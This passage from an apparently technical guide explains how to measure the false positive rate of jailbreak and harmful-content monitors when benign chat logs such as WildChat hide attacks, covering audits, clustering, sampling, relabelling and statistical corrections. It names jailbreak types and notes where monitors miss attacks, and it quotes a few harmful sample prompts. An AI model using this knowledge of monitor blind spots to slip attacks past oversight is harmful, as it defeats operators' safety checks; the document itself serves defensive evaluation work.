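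If the screening step also caught 85% of the jailbreaks in WildChat, the true number would be about 64, or 0.32%. It probably caught fewer, because most of the jailbreaks in the benchmark carry plainly harmful requests that the team inserted, while real users often attach something milder. In real traffic from ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on chatbot replies caught 54.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 83.5% for one trained on users' messages. If screening found only half of the jailbreaks in WildChat, the true rate would be 0.55%.

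The definition of a jailbreak matters even more. JailbreaksOverTime covers only universal, handwritten jailbreaks that work in a single message. It leaves out role-play built around one particular request, attacks spread over several messages, and undisguised harmful requests. Mistral sometimes answers such requests, so some of them were probably among the 1,200 prompts the team read. The 1,150 or so that were not jailbreaks appear to have stayed in the benign set. If a tenth of those were plainly harmful requests, the contamination rate by this report's definition would be about 0.86%.

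However, the 54 jailbreaks come from unfiltered traffic. An evaluator who first drops the conversations that WildChat's publishers flagged as toxic would probably drop some of the 54 too, so the bound applies to the log as Piet and colleagues used it, but not necessarily to a cleaned subset.

An evaluator who repeats the audit can improve it with little extra work by collecting several replies to each prompt. One reply per prompt will miss jailbreaks that work only some of the time. In one WildChat conversation, an expert using the tool of Jin and colleagues saw ChatGPT decline a jailbreak and then comply when the user sent the same text again. If a jailbreak works on half of its attempts, three replies would expose it 87.5% of the time. Very long prompts are also worth reading separately, because Mistral may not answer them and Kim and colleagues found many jailbreak attempts among the longest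 prompts in WildChat.

Combining reply screening with a classifier that reads prompts also helps, though less than their separate recall figures suggest, because the two methods tend to miss the same attacks. Of the jailbreaks that the team's trained detector missed, 57% drew a harmful reply, and active monitoring caught 75% of those. It therefore caught about 43% of the detector's misses, roughly half its recall on jailbreaks in general.

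### Clustering with human review

Many jailbreaks are variations on a few themes, so reviewers can save time by reading similar conversations together. *JailbreakHunter* places similar conversations near each other on a map and adds the 666 published jailbreaks for comparison. The colour of each region shows how often attacks there succeeded. A reviewer selects a region, looks at its most frequent words, then opens individual conversations.

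Both logs are too large to review in full, so the experts began with filters. One expert selected English conversations with GPT-4 in LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's filter had flagged, which left 399. The content-warning trick stood out on the map as a group of 28 conversations, 25 of them marked as successful attacks. Another expert filtered WildChat for conversations in which the model first refused and later produced harmful text, which left 503. Among them, the expert found the user who repeated a jailbreak until it worked. All nine experts who tried the tool found jailbreaks, and eight agreed that it made them easy to identify.

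The 25 successes are less impressive than they seem because the tool counts an attack as successful if OpenAI's filter flagged any of the model's replies, and the expert had already selected flagged conversations. The experts' searches also covered the part of the logs that an evaluator would normally remove before measuring a false positive rate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot capture all subtle jailbreaks.

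To find hidden attacks, an evaluator would have to map the unflagged conversations instead and read those closest to known jailbreaks. The map would no longer show where attacks succeed, because none of the replies would be flagged. Clustering also works best on jailbreaks that many people use, so a single polite request for malware would probably be grouped with ordinary programming questions, and a reviewer would have no reason to read it.

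### Reading a random sample

All of the searches above can miss an attack without any sign that they did. Only a random sample, read by people, can be used to estimate how many attacks remain in the whole set. This method also takes the most work, because nearly every message will be harmless.

If someone reads n random messages and finds no attack, the contamination rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the contamination rate is p, the probability of finding no attack in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n.

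| Readings without an attack | Upper bound on p | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 250 hours |

An operator who allows a false positive rate of 0.1% would need at least the 6,000 readings. Even if hidden attacks made up only 0.05% of the benign set, they could account for half of the allowed flags.

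The rule applies only if the readers find nothing. At WildChat's known contamination rate, 6,000 readings would turn up about 16 attacks, so the evaluator would have an estimate instead of a bound, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.15% to 0.43%. The interval is wide, but the estimate would include the universal jailbreaks that Mistral refused, which the JailbreaksOverTime search could not find.

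The rule also holds only if the readers recognise every attack. If they recognise 80%, the bound from 6,000 clean readings rises from 0.05% to about 0.06%. The sample must also come from across the whole set, because the first 6,000 messages in a file could all come from one month or one platform.

Sampling is most useful as a check on a search that takes less work. Nobody read the roughly 18,500 prompts in JailbreaksOverTime whose replies the filter had passed. If people had read about 1,000 of these at random and found no attacks, that would have shown that the search missed at most 54 jailbreaks, the same number it found. The check in *sharetrawl* worked this way, but it would have been much stronger if people had read the 2,000 conversations.

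### Reading only the flagged messages

An evaluator who just needs one monitor's false positive rate can avoid most of this work by reading only the messages it flags. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages with 274 hidden attacks, the monitor flags 347. Reading them shows that 247 are attacks and 100 are false alarms. Dividing 100 by the 99,753 messages not known to be attacks gives a false positive rate of 0.1002%, and the true rate is 0.1003%. The 27 missed attacks hardly matter because they only make the count of harmless messages slightly too high.

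This holds even if the monitor misses many attacks. Suppose the set contains another 2,000 attacks that the monitor never flags. The reader sees the same 347 messages and reports the same 0.1002%, while the true rate is now 0.1023%. The monitor's recall on the hidden attacks has dropped from 90% to 11%, but the reader can't tell this from the flagged messages. Measuring recall requires searching the unflagged messages too.

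The result depends on the readers' judgement. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) read some of their small guard model's errors on public benchmarks. The prompts labelled safe included "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" and a question about slipping something into food or drink so that it would look less suspicious. The team concluded that the model's true false positive rate is lower than the benchmark results suggest. They don't say how many prompts were mislabelled, so we can't tell how much lower.

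Their examples also include "How much is a fatal dose?", which a nurse or a worried parent might ask. It is fair to call that label questionable, but the prompt is borderline, not a clear attack. Developers who judge their own monitor's flags have a reason to see attacks in such cases. Mixing in some unflagged messages and hiding the monitor's scores would make their judgments more trustworthy.

Zaratiana and colleagues also found prompts whose "unsafe" labels were doubtful. These included a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number, and fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had judged with the rest of the conversation in view. If an evaluator checks a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts by reading only the disagreements between monitor and label, the corrections can only improve the monitor's score. When the monitor flags a harmless prompt that the benchmark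 wrongly labels unsafe, the two agree, and nobody checks it. A benign reference does not have this problem, because every flag in it disagrees with the label.

A very small sample of flagged requests can show that a benign set contains hidden attacks, but not how common they are. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş took their labels from the original sources without checking them. Their full prompt-injection filter flagged 143 requests labeled benign that a simpler version did not. They drew eight of these at random, and two had label problems. One asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system and ended with a string of text meant to defeat safety training, so the filter was right to flag it. The other asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the labels did not cover. Four of the eight were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe.

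They note that two in eight is not an estimate of the error rate. One clear attack in eight gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 53%, so the 143 flags could include between one attack and about 75. Reading the other 135 at 30 seconds each would take just over an hour.

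## Decide what counts as an attack and relabel

The correct label for a suspicious message depends on what the monitor is supposed to flag, so someone has to write that down before labeling the message. Of the eight flagged requests that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read, one asked for sexually explicit fiction. That flag is a false positive if the monitor looks for prompt injections, but a correct detection if it enforces a ban on sexual content.

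### Four messages under two policies

A monitor for a harmful-content policy should flag requests for things the operator forbids, such as malware and explicit sexual material. A monitor for an attack-attempt policy should flag any attempt to get around the model's safety training or the operator's instructions, whatever the user wants and whether or not the attempt works.

| Message | Harmful-content policy | Attack-attempt policy |
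|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt asking for malware, which the model refuses | Attack if the policy covers requests, benign if it covers only replies | Attack |
| Do Anything Now text followed by a sum | Benign | Attack |
| Plain request for an explicit story | Violation | Benign |
| User tells the chatbot to ignore the user's own earlier instructions | Benign | Benign, or an attack if the policy covers every override |

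Published datasets differ in how they label failed jailbreaks. In ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues labelled the user's message, so a jailbreak counts even if the chatbot refused. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) judged the chatbot's reply, and in one prompt they told the judge to give a refusal the lowest threat score. They tested 21 guard models and judges on a sample of ToxicChat, and none matched more than 77% of the labels, although several matched 98% on another benchmark. Different treatment of refused requests may partly explain the gap.

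Piet and colleagues allow their main detector to label an unsuccessful jailbreak as either benign or malicious, because it is meant to block the successful ones. But if the label is based on success, the same prompt can be an attack in one log and benign in another, depending on which model answered. A monitor that reads only the user's message cannot determine whether the model will refuse, so it makes more sense to judge it on the message alone.

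A Do Anything Now prompt followed by an arithmetic problem contains no harmful request. It would probably still count as unsafe under the policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team. That policy has a jailbreak category for explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's conditioning. An operator might agree, since someone who tests a jailbreak on an arithmetic problem may send a harmful request next.

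The same policy also covers sexual content, copyright violations and false political information, so Qwen3Guard is a poor choice for cleaning a cyberattack monitor's benign reference.

The Qwen policy protects only the system prompt and the model's conditioning, so a user's request to forget their own earlier question should not count as a jailbreak under it, though it would under a policy against any instruction to ignore earlier instructions. If the log leaves out the operator's instructions, a reader may be unable to tell whether the user meant those or their own.

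These choices can greatly change the measured false positive rate. Suppose 10,000 messages include 60 requests for explicit stories and 20 jailbreak prompts with harmless questions. The rest are benign under both policies. A monitor flags 50 of the story requests, 15 of the jailbreak prompts and 10 other messages. The harmful-content policy counts only the story requests as attacks, so the monitor has 25 false positives among 9,940 benign messages, a rate of 0.25%. The attack-attempt policy counts only the jailbreak prompts, so the monitor has 60 among 9,980, a rate of 0.60%.

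### Relabelling JailbreakHub

Piet and colleagues had to settle such questions when they built JailbreaksOverTime. One of their sources was JailbreakHub, whose prompts come from Reddit, Discord and the websites AIPRM and FlowGPT. They took 3,219 prompts it lists as jailbreaks and had 2,674 left after removing duplicates.

| Group | Prompts | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios found with keywords | 1,036 | 0 |
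| Prompts with phrases typical of universal jailbreaks | 318 | 223 |
| All others | 1,320 | 715 |
| Total | 2,674 | 938 |

The team read all 1,320 prompts in the last two groups and sorted them into six categories: universal jailbreaks without a harmful request, universal jailbreaks with one, jailbreaks for a single purpose, harmful requests without a jailbreak, benign or borderline prompts, and metadata, such as instructions on how to use a prompt. They kept only the universal jailbreaks. Across the whole collection, they found 866 without a harmful request and 72 with one, for a total of 938, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 900.

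Piet and colleagues left out 65% of the prompts that JailbreakHub lists as jailbreaks because they limited their study to universal jailbreaks, which they expected attackers to share and reuse most. Many of the excluded prompts were long stories meant to draw explicit content from a poorly trained model. Such a prompt may well be a jailbreak, but nobody can reuse it for a different harmful request, so the 65% is not an error rate. The team also acknowledges that JailbreakHub's creators did not design it for testing detectors.

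Prompts outside this scope are not necessarily benign. The team discarded them from JailbreakHub, but in WildChat they appear to have stayed in the benign set. An evaluator who borrows a narrow definition of an attack should put all harmful prompts outside it in a separate group instead of counting them as benign.

Piet and colleagues then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, which makes the labels less ambiguous. A bare jailbreak is an attack only under the attack-attempt policy, but a jailbreak with a request for something the operator forbids is an attack under both policies.

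### How four researchers labelled ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues took their definition of toxicity from earlier research on offensive language. Four researchers first labelled the same 720 messages and agreed on 96.11% of them. They used the label chosen by at least three of the four, which made 7.22% of the messages toxic.

The 96.11% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most messages are obviously harmless. Two people who picked labels at random, each calling 7.22% of messages toxic, would agree 86.6% of the time. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the 96.11% is an average over pairs of researchers, kappa is about 0.71. The 3.89% on which they disagreed is equivalent to 28 messages, more than half the number they labelled toxic.

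After the trial, two researchers read each message that Perspective had not screened out, and the team discussed every conflict until they agreed. They then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages among those they had labelled non-toxic, so this check could add toxic labels but not remove any. That suits a benign reference, where a missed attack does more damage than losing a few harmless messages. The team labelled jailbreaks by the same process.

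In a blog post, Lin and colleagues report that 7.18% of ToxicChat messages are toxic and 1.78% are jailbreaks, while their paper gives 7.10% and 1.75%, or about eight and three fewer messages. Neither explains the difference. Three labels out of about 180 jailbreaks can change recall by almost two percentage points, so anyone who uses ToxicChat should record which release of the labels they used.

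### Corrections of other moderation datasets

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) automatically corrected labels in 11 datasets. They turned each text into an embedding and compared its label with those of the most similar texts. They used how often similar texts shared a label to estimate how many labels in each class were wrong. They then changed that many labels, starting with those that agreed least with the labels of similar texts.

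Zhu and colleagues changed 6.96% of the labels in BeaverTails, which contains more than 300,000 pairs of questions and chatbot answers, and 4.46% in the related SafeRLHF. The highest figure was 15.11%, for a dataset from Anthropic, mostly because of how they had derived its labels. The original annotators had only picked the less harmful of two conversations, and Zhu and colleagues labeled each pick "harmless" even if both conversations were harmful.

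To check the method, people reread 2,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The method had marked 1,000 of the labels as wrong, and people agreed that 415 of these were wrong. They also found 189 wrong labels among the other 1,000. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method catches 68.7% of errors (415 of 604), but this holds only for a sample in which half the labels are marked. In the full dataset, the method marked 4.82% of the labels, so if both samples are typical, it found about a tenth of the errors.

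The same calculation implies that a fifth of all the labels are wrong, which is hard to explain by carelessness. In the original data, a comment counted as toxic if at least 30% of crowd workers called it toxic. The new readers may have used a different standard.

Whether one label correction in BeaverTails is right also depends on the policy. A user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the chatbot answers that this is illegal. Zhu and colleagues changed the label from unsafe to safe. The new label is right for a monitor that classifies whole exchanges, but a monitor that checks only requests should probably still flag the question.

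They also measured how the new labels affected classifiers trained on them. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a small language model. "Agreed labels" are test cases where the original and corrected labels match.

| Dataset | Original labels for training and testing | Corrected labels for training and testing | Original training, agreed labels | Corrected training, agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
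| BeaverTails | 88.44% | 92.14% | 91.64% | 92.05% |
| SafeRLHF | 86.04% | 91.38% | 90.22% | 91.28% |

Correcting the training data improved the classifier, but most of the apparent gain comes from the change in the test labels. On cases with agreed labels, training on corrected data added 0.4 points for BeaverTails and 1.1 for SafeRLHF, though these cases exclude the disputed ones, where better training might help most. On the 2,000 reread comments, BERT's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 47.3 to 53.9 out of 100.

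*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a larger correction at the company FutureAGI. The team collected 48,218 texts from private sources and public datasets, including ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each text and explained its decision, and the team checked samples of the proposed changes. The relabelling changed 20.9% of the labels, 9,738 from violation to compliant and 341 the other way. If the paper's final counts include these changes, the number of compliant texts rose from 17,711 to 27,108.

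The rule for accepting label changes also affects the size of the compliant pool. Among 17,004 images, Gemini's proposed labels would have moved 2,104 from violation to compliant and 1,353 from compliant to violation. The team accepted changes in both directions for text, but for images it kept every original violation label to avoid losing unsafe content. The image rule could therefore only shrink the compliant pool, by up to 1,353 images, whereas the text rule would have added a net 751.

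Avinash and colleagues blame keyword-based labelling for many of the original errors, which is plausible because keywords often appear in harmless text. But they give no error rate for Gemini's labels, which they used both to train their own monitor and to test it against other guard models. Their monitor may have outperformed the others partly because it had learned the same policy that produced the test labels.

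In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of the 1,725 prompts and replies in the test set of WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the guard model WildGuard. Agreement between labelers (kappa) was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the reply was. The team took the majority label, dropped cases where no two people agreed, and inspected those where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority.

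The team checked the training set less carefully. It includes 944 harmful and 944 benign prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, labeled by OpenAI's moderation filter. The team did not audit these labels, so the benign prompts may include hidden attacks. Those prompts make up only about 1% of the training data, so the effect on WildGuard is probably small.

Correcting labels doesn't always change which method scores highest. *DRAFT* (2026) presents a method for judging whether an AI agent has behaved safely, and reports a test on a benchmark whose labels the team had revised with help from GPT-5.2. The method still had the highest accuracy, for example 80.3% with one small model, against 74.2% for the next best method. The paper nevertheless recommends that other researchers keep the original labels.

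A model can also guess accurate labels from irrelevant features. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks that combine a picture with a request. In one of them, the unsafe pictures tended to be larger. A rule that used only image size got 82.3% of cases right, which matched or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested. They released a corrected subset in which the rule does no better than chance.

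Text datasets can have the same fault. In JailbreaksOverTime, the benign prompts come from WildChat and almost all the attacks come from jailbreak collections, so a detector could partly learn to recognise which source a prompt came from. Before relying on relabelled data, an evaluator can check whether message length or formatting alone predicts the label.

### People, single judges and panels

People can reread doubtful cases quickly. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a project in which a language model labelled conversations between software developers. A second classifier picked out 1,874 doubtful labels, about 1.5% of the total. Two researchers reviewed these in about 16 hours, or about 31 seconds per label, and changed 169 of them.

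The researchers could see the model's label and explanation as they read, which may have made them less likely to disagree with the model. For a benign reference, it is safer to hide the label until the reader has decided.

Model judges are cheaper, and evaluators often combine several in a panel. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

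Suleymanov and colleagues compared several arrangements on chatbot replies to nine kinds of attack. Three people had labelled the replies under a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and agreed with a kappa of 0.786. The table shows how often each arrangement matched the human labels when run on each of two underlying models.

| Arrangement | Llama 3 70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
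| One judge that reasons before deciding | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Several agents that vote | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| One judge with the MLCommons policy | 85.4% | 89.8% |
| JailJudge, whose agents vote and refine their explanations | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| CourtGuard, with two rounds of debate about written policies | 91.6% | 91.4% |

Voting did not improve on a single judge. All the agents in a vote ran on the same model, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. The more elaborate JailJudge panel did much better, but a single judge with the right policy came close to it with far less work.

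The policy helped because the human labellers had used the same one. On eight benchmarks labelled under various policies, the judge with the MLCommons policy was less accurate than the reasoning judge, scoring 80.6% against 85.0% with Llama and 81.0% against 83.6% with GPT-OSS. An evaluator should therefore give a judge the operator's own policy, since a general safety policy may make the labels worse.

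*PolyGuard* (2025) accounts for differences in labelling policy when it tests a multilingual guard model. Two of its test sets contained some harmless prompts among the harmful ones, so GPT-4o labelled every prompt, once with the instructions for Llama Guard 3 and once with those for Aegis, another guard model. This gave two sets of correct answers. If a monitor does well on only one set of answers, the labelling policy explains at least part of its score.

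None of these judges is accurate enough to clean a reference set on its own when the false positive budget is low. CourtGuard with GPT-OSS caught 95.7% of the unsafe replies but also rejected 11.5% of the safe ones. Ordinary chat messages are much easier to judge, so it would wrongly reject a smaller share of them, but even 1% is ten times a false positive budget of 0.1%. If the judge resembles the monitor, deleting everything it rejects would also make the measured false positive rate too low. The judge is more useful for selecting messages for people to review.

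The reasons a model judge gives for its labels also need checking. Suleymanov and colleagues list replies that a benchmark labeled safe and CourtGuard labeled unsafe. In one, a chatbot recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. CourtGuard cited a rule against false information, especially where it may cause public harm or panic. The new label is reasonable under that rule, since the advice is false and could hurt someone, but it would be wrong for a monitor that looks only for jailbreaks.

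### Borderline requests and three-way labels

Readers still disagree about some prompts after reading them carefully. A majority vote hides this disagreement, because a prompt that two of three readers call harmful gets the same label as one that all three call harmful. Giving disputed prompts a third label keeps them visible.

Qwen3Guard calls content "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or different applications would disagree about it. To find examples, the Qwen team split its training data in half. On one half, it trained strict and loose models by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and it used both to label the other half. Where the two disagreed, the label became "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. (The paper contradicts itself on whether more safe examples make a model stricter or looser.)

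In the training data, "controversial" means that models trained on different mixtures of the same data disagreed. These cases probably overlap with those that people disagree on, but the team did not ask people to identify them. CourtGuard's judge instead gives one to three points for breaking the written policy and one to three for practical danger, and labels a total of four "borderline". A reply that clearly breaks the policy but poses little danger therefore gets the same label as one that is moderately bad on both counts.

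An operator can treat the cases Qwen3Guard labels controversial as either unsafe or safe. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version of the model under both settings.

| Test set | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The Aegis labels evidently follow a stricter policy than those of ToxicChat or the OpenAI set. Rao and colleagues similarly found that the permissive version of the Aegis guard model did better on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, while the defensive version did better on Aegis.

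The choice of setting also affects comparisons between guard models. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 across seven test sets, using whichever setting scored better on each. With either setting used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of one version of PolyGuard. Picking the better setting requires already having the correct labels, so the lower figure is closer to what an operator should expect.

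The policy used to measure a false positive rate should settle as many borderline requests as possible. For example, if an operator allows explanations of published exploits, the question about the Equifax breach is benign and a flag on it is a false positive. If readers still disagree about a message after applying the policy, the evaluator can calculate the rate with and without those messages.

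Suppose a reference of 10,000 messages contains 9,700 benign messages, 250 borderline requests and 50 attacks. The monitor flags 20 of the benign messages and 100 of the borderline requests. If borderline requests count as benign, the false positive rate is 120 out of 9,950, or 1.21%. If the evaluator leaves them out, the rate is 20 out of 9,700, or 0.21%.

Both figures are useful, and so is the monitor's 40% flag rate on borderline requests. The 0.21% alone would mislead an operator whose users often send such requests. For example, a security company's customers might ask about exploits every day, and this monitor would interrupt many of them.

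## Correct the estimate, set the threshold and report it

Once people have read a monitor's flags under a written policy, an evaluator can correct its false positive rate with little more than subtraction. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 prompts from a chat log. An evaluator who treats the whole log as benign reports a false positive rate of 1.0%. Readers then find 30 attacks, 10 borderline requests and 60 benign prompts among the flags. The evaluator removes the 30 attacks from both the flags and the reference.

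| Borderline requests | Benign flags | Benign prompts | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 60 | 9,960 | 0.60% | 0.47% to 0.77% |
| Counted as benign | 70 | 9,970 | 0.70% | 0.56% to 0.89% |

As before, attacks that the monitor missed hardly affect the rates. If the log contains another 30, the rates rise from 0.602% to 0.604% and from 0.702% to 0.704%. An estimate that leaves out borderline requests should also leave out the unflagged ones, but removing even 200 of those would raise the lower rate only to 0.61%. Chance variation in the number of benign flags has a much larger effect, as the intervals show.

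The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small proportions but assumes that the prompts are independent. Chat logs contain many copies of the same templates, so the real uncertainty is larger. For the false positive rate of one of their filters, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş got an interval of 5.0% to 7.4% with Wilson's method, and 4.0% to 8.2% when they resampled whole groups of related texts.

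If there are too many flags to read, a random sample is enough. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, and readers check a random 100 of the flagged prompts and find that 60 are benign. The false positive rate is then roughly 0.5% to 0.7%.

### When the readers make mistakes

The correction so far assumes that the readers are always right. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and the formula works equally well for people who label flags.

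Let θ be the true share of attacks among the flags and r the share that the readers call attacks. Their sensitivity, Se, is the share of attacks they recognise, and their specificity, Sp, is the share of benign messages they call benign. The readers' attack labels come from attacks they recognise and benign messages they misjudge:

r = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

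θ = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the readers have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and call 30% of the flags attacks, θ is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. In 100 flags, the readers recognise on average 22.5 of the 25 attacks and mistake 7.5 of the 75 benign prompts for attacks, for a total of 30. This correction raises the false positive rate in the worked example from 0.70% to 0.75% when borderline requests are counted as benign.

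Someone has to measure Se and Sp, for instance by giving the readers messages that a panel of experts has already labelled. Lee and colleagues provide an interval for θ that includes the uncertainty in these measurements. If the readers correctly labelled 45 of 50 known attacks and 45 of 50 known benign messages, the interval runs from 10% to 39%. The false positive rate then lies between about 0.61% and 0.90%.

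The test messages should resemble the flagged messages. Benign messages that a monitor flags are often harder to judge than ordinary ones, so readers might have 99% specificity on random log messages but only 90% on flagged ones. If the evaluator used 99% in the example, the formula would give a share of 33%, which is further from the true 25% than the uncorrected estimate of 30%.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the test messages differ from the flags, provided the readers' errors depend only on whether a message is an attack. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines what happens when that condition fails. For the same judge grading answers to biology questions, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. The formula divides by this quantity, so an error in r is multiplied by about 11 at 0.09, compared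 with 1.25 at the example's 0.80.

Fiedler also found a case where using the same error rates for two models gave a confident but wrong answer about which was more accurate. Two monitors can flag different kinds of message, so an evaluator comparing them should measure the readers' error rates separately on each monitor's flags.

The formula can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced negative estimates with zero. This is a reasonable way to report a share, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

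Negative estimates are especially likely if an evaluator uses the formula to find the contamination rate of an entire log. Suppose 0.274% of messages are attacks, and a model judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The judge labels 1.24% of messages as attacks, and most of those labels are wrong. If the evaluator takes the specificity to be 99.3%, the estimated contamination rate is 0.61%, but if they take it to be 98.7%, the estimate is negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 4,200 benign messages. The formula is much more useful on the messages a monitor flags, because attacks are common among them.

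### Combining a model judge with human readers

When a monitor produces thousands of flags, a language model can label all of them while people label a random sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of labels. Applied to a monitor's flags, the version that Fiedler describes, PPI++, is:

estimated share of attacks = h + λ(m − m′)

Here h is the share of the sample that people label as attacks, m′ is the share of the same sample that the model labels as attacks, and m is the share of all the flags that the model labels as attacks. The weight λ determines how much the model's labels affect the result. The original method sets λ to 1, and PPI++ chooses the value that gives the smallest variance.

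Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, and the model labels 350 of the flagged prompts as attacks. People read 200 of the flagged prompts and find 60 attacks. The model labelled 54 of those 60 as attacks, along with 20 of the 140 benign prompts, for a total of 74.

| Method | λ | Estimated share of attacks | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 0 | 30.0% | ±5.7 points |
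| Original method | 1 | 28.0% | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.68 | 28.6% | ±4.0 points |

The PPI++ estimate implies 714 benign flags and a false positive rate of 0.72%. Without the model, people would have had to read about 340 messages to get an equally precise estimate, about 140 more than they read with it.

The model doesn't have to be accurate, because people's labels correct its average error, though a poor model saves them little work. But their labels must be correct, and the messages they read must be a random sample of the flags. If they read the 200 highest-scoring flags, they would probably find more attacks than in a random 200, and the estimated false positive rate would be too low.

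Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human-labeled sample differs from the remaining data, even in cases where Rogan-Gladen is not. But in Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while Rogan-Gladen intervals based on shared error rates often missed it. PPI++ is therefore the safer choice if people can label a fresh random sample of each monitor's flags. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the only available error rates come from earlier work and we have good reason to think they still apply.

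### Testing whether a monitor meets its budget

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether the false positive rate is below the budget. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (January 2026) published a way to test whether a rate is below a limit using an imperfect judge. They designed it for a language model's failure rate, but it can also check the share of benign messages among a monitor's flags.

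Suppose a monitor flags 1,200 of 120,000 messages, or 1%, and the budget is 0.8%. The monitor meets the budget if fewer than about 80% of its flags are benign. People label 200 random flags, and a model labels all 1,200. Comparing the two sets of labels on the 200 shows that the model labels 90% of benign flags and 10% of attacks as benign.

If exactly 80% of the flags were benign, the model would call 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of them benign. The monitor should therefore pass only if the model calls clearly fewer than 74% benign. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a monitor, the cut-off is:

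c = α′ − 1.645·√[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·u(1 − u)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·v(1 − v)/n₀]

In this formula, α is the 80% limit and α′ is the 74% figure. The model correctly labels a share u of benign flags as benign and wrongly labels a share v of attacks as benign. The model alone labels n = 1,000 flags, and the human sample contains n₁ benign flags and n₀ attacks. The three terms under the root allow for chance variation in the model's 1,000 labels, the uncertainty in u and the uncertainty in v. With 140 benign flags and 60 attacks in the human sample, the cut-off is 69.8%.

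If 70% of the flags are really benign, the model will label about 66% of them benign and the monitor will probably pass. An operator who assumed the model's labels were correct would instead use a cut-off of about 78%. If 84% of a monitor's flags were benign, its true rate would be above the budget, but it would still pass that cut-off more often than not.

A weak judge can make the test worse than one based on the human labels alone. The judge in this example helps, according to the condition Feng and colleagues derive for large samples. A judge that was right 85% of the time on both benign flags and attacks would make the test less likely to pass a good monitor than if it used only the 200 human labels. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies, tests based on prediction-powered inference were usually more likely to pass a good model, but their own method has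 the advantage of showing how the judge's two error rates affect the result.

Feng and colleagues describe the 5% limit as guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for very small human samples or rare failures. Applying the test to the flags is therefore safer than applying it to a whole log with a budget of 0.1%. Feng and colleagues also assume that the human labels are correct, and warn against using the same data to choose the judge and to measure its error rates.

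### Bounds when contamination is uncertain

If nobody can read the flags, for example because a paper reports only a rate, a reader can still work out a range. Solving the formula for the apparent rate for f gives:

f = (a − p·t) / (1 − p)

For WildChat, the table uses the range worked out earlier from the audit by Piet and colleagues, with p between 0.274% and 0.86%.

| Apparent rate | True rate if recall on hidden attacks is unknown | True rate if that recall is 50% to 90% |
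|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.14% to 1.01% | 0.23% to 0.87% |
| 0.3% | 0% to 0.30% | 0% to 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 0% to 0.10% | No possible value |

The true rate is lowest when contamination and recall are highest, because attacks then account for the most flags. In the last row, hidden attacks alone would produce an apparent rate of at least 0.137%, so an apparent rate of 0.1% is inconsistent with the assumed contamination and recall. Either the log contains fewer attacks than assumed, or the monitor misses more of them.

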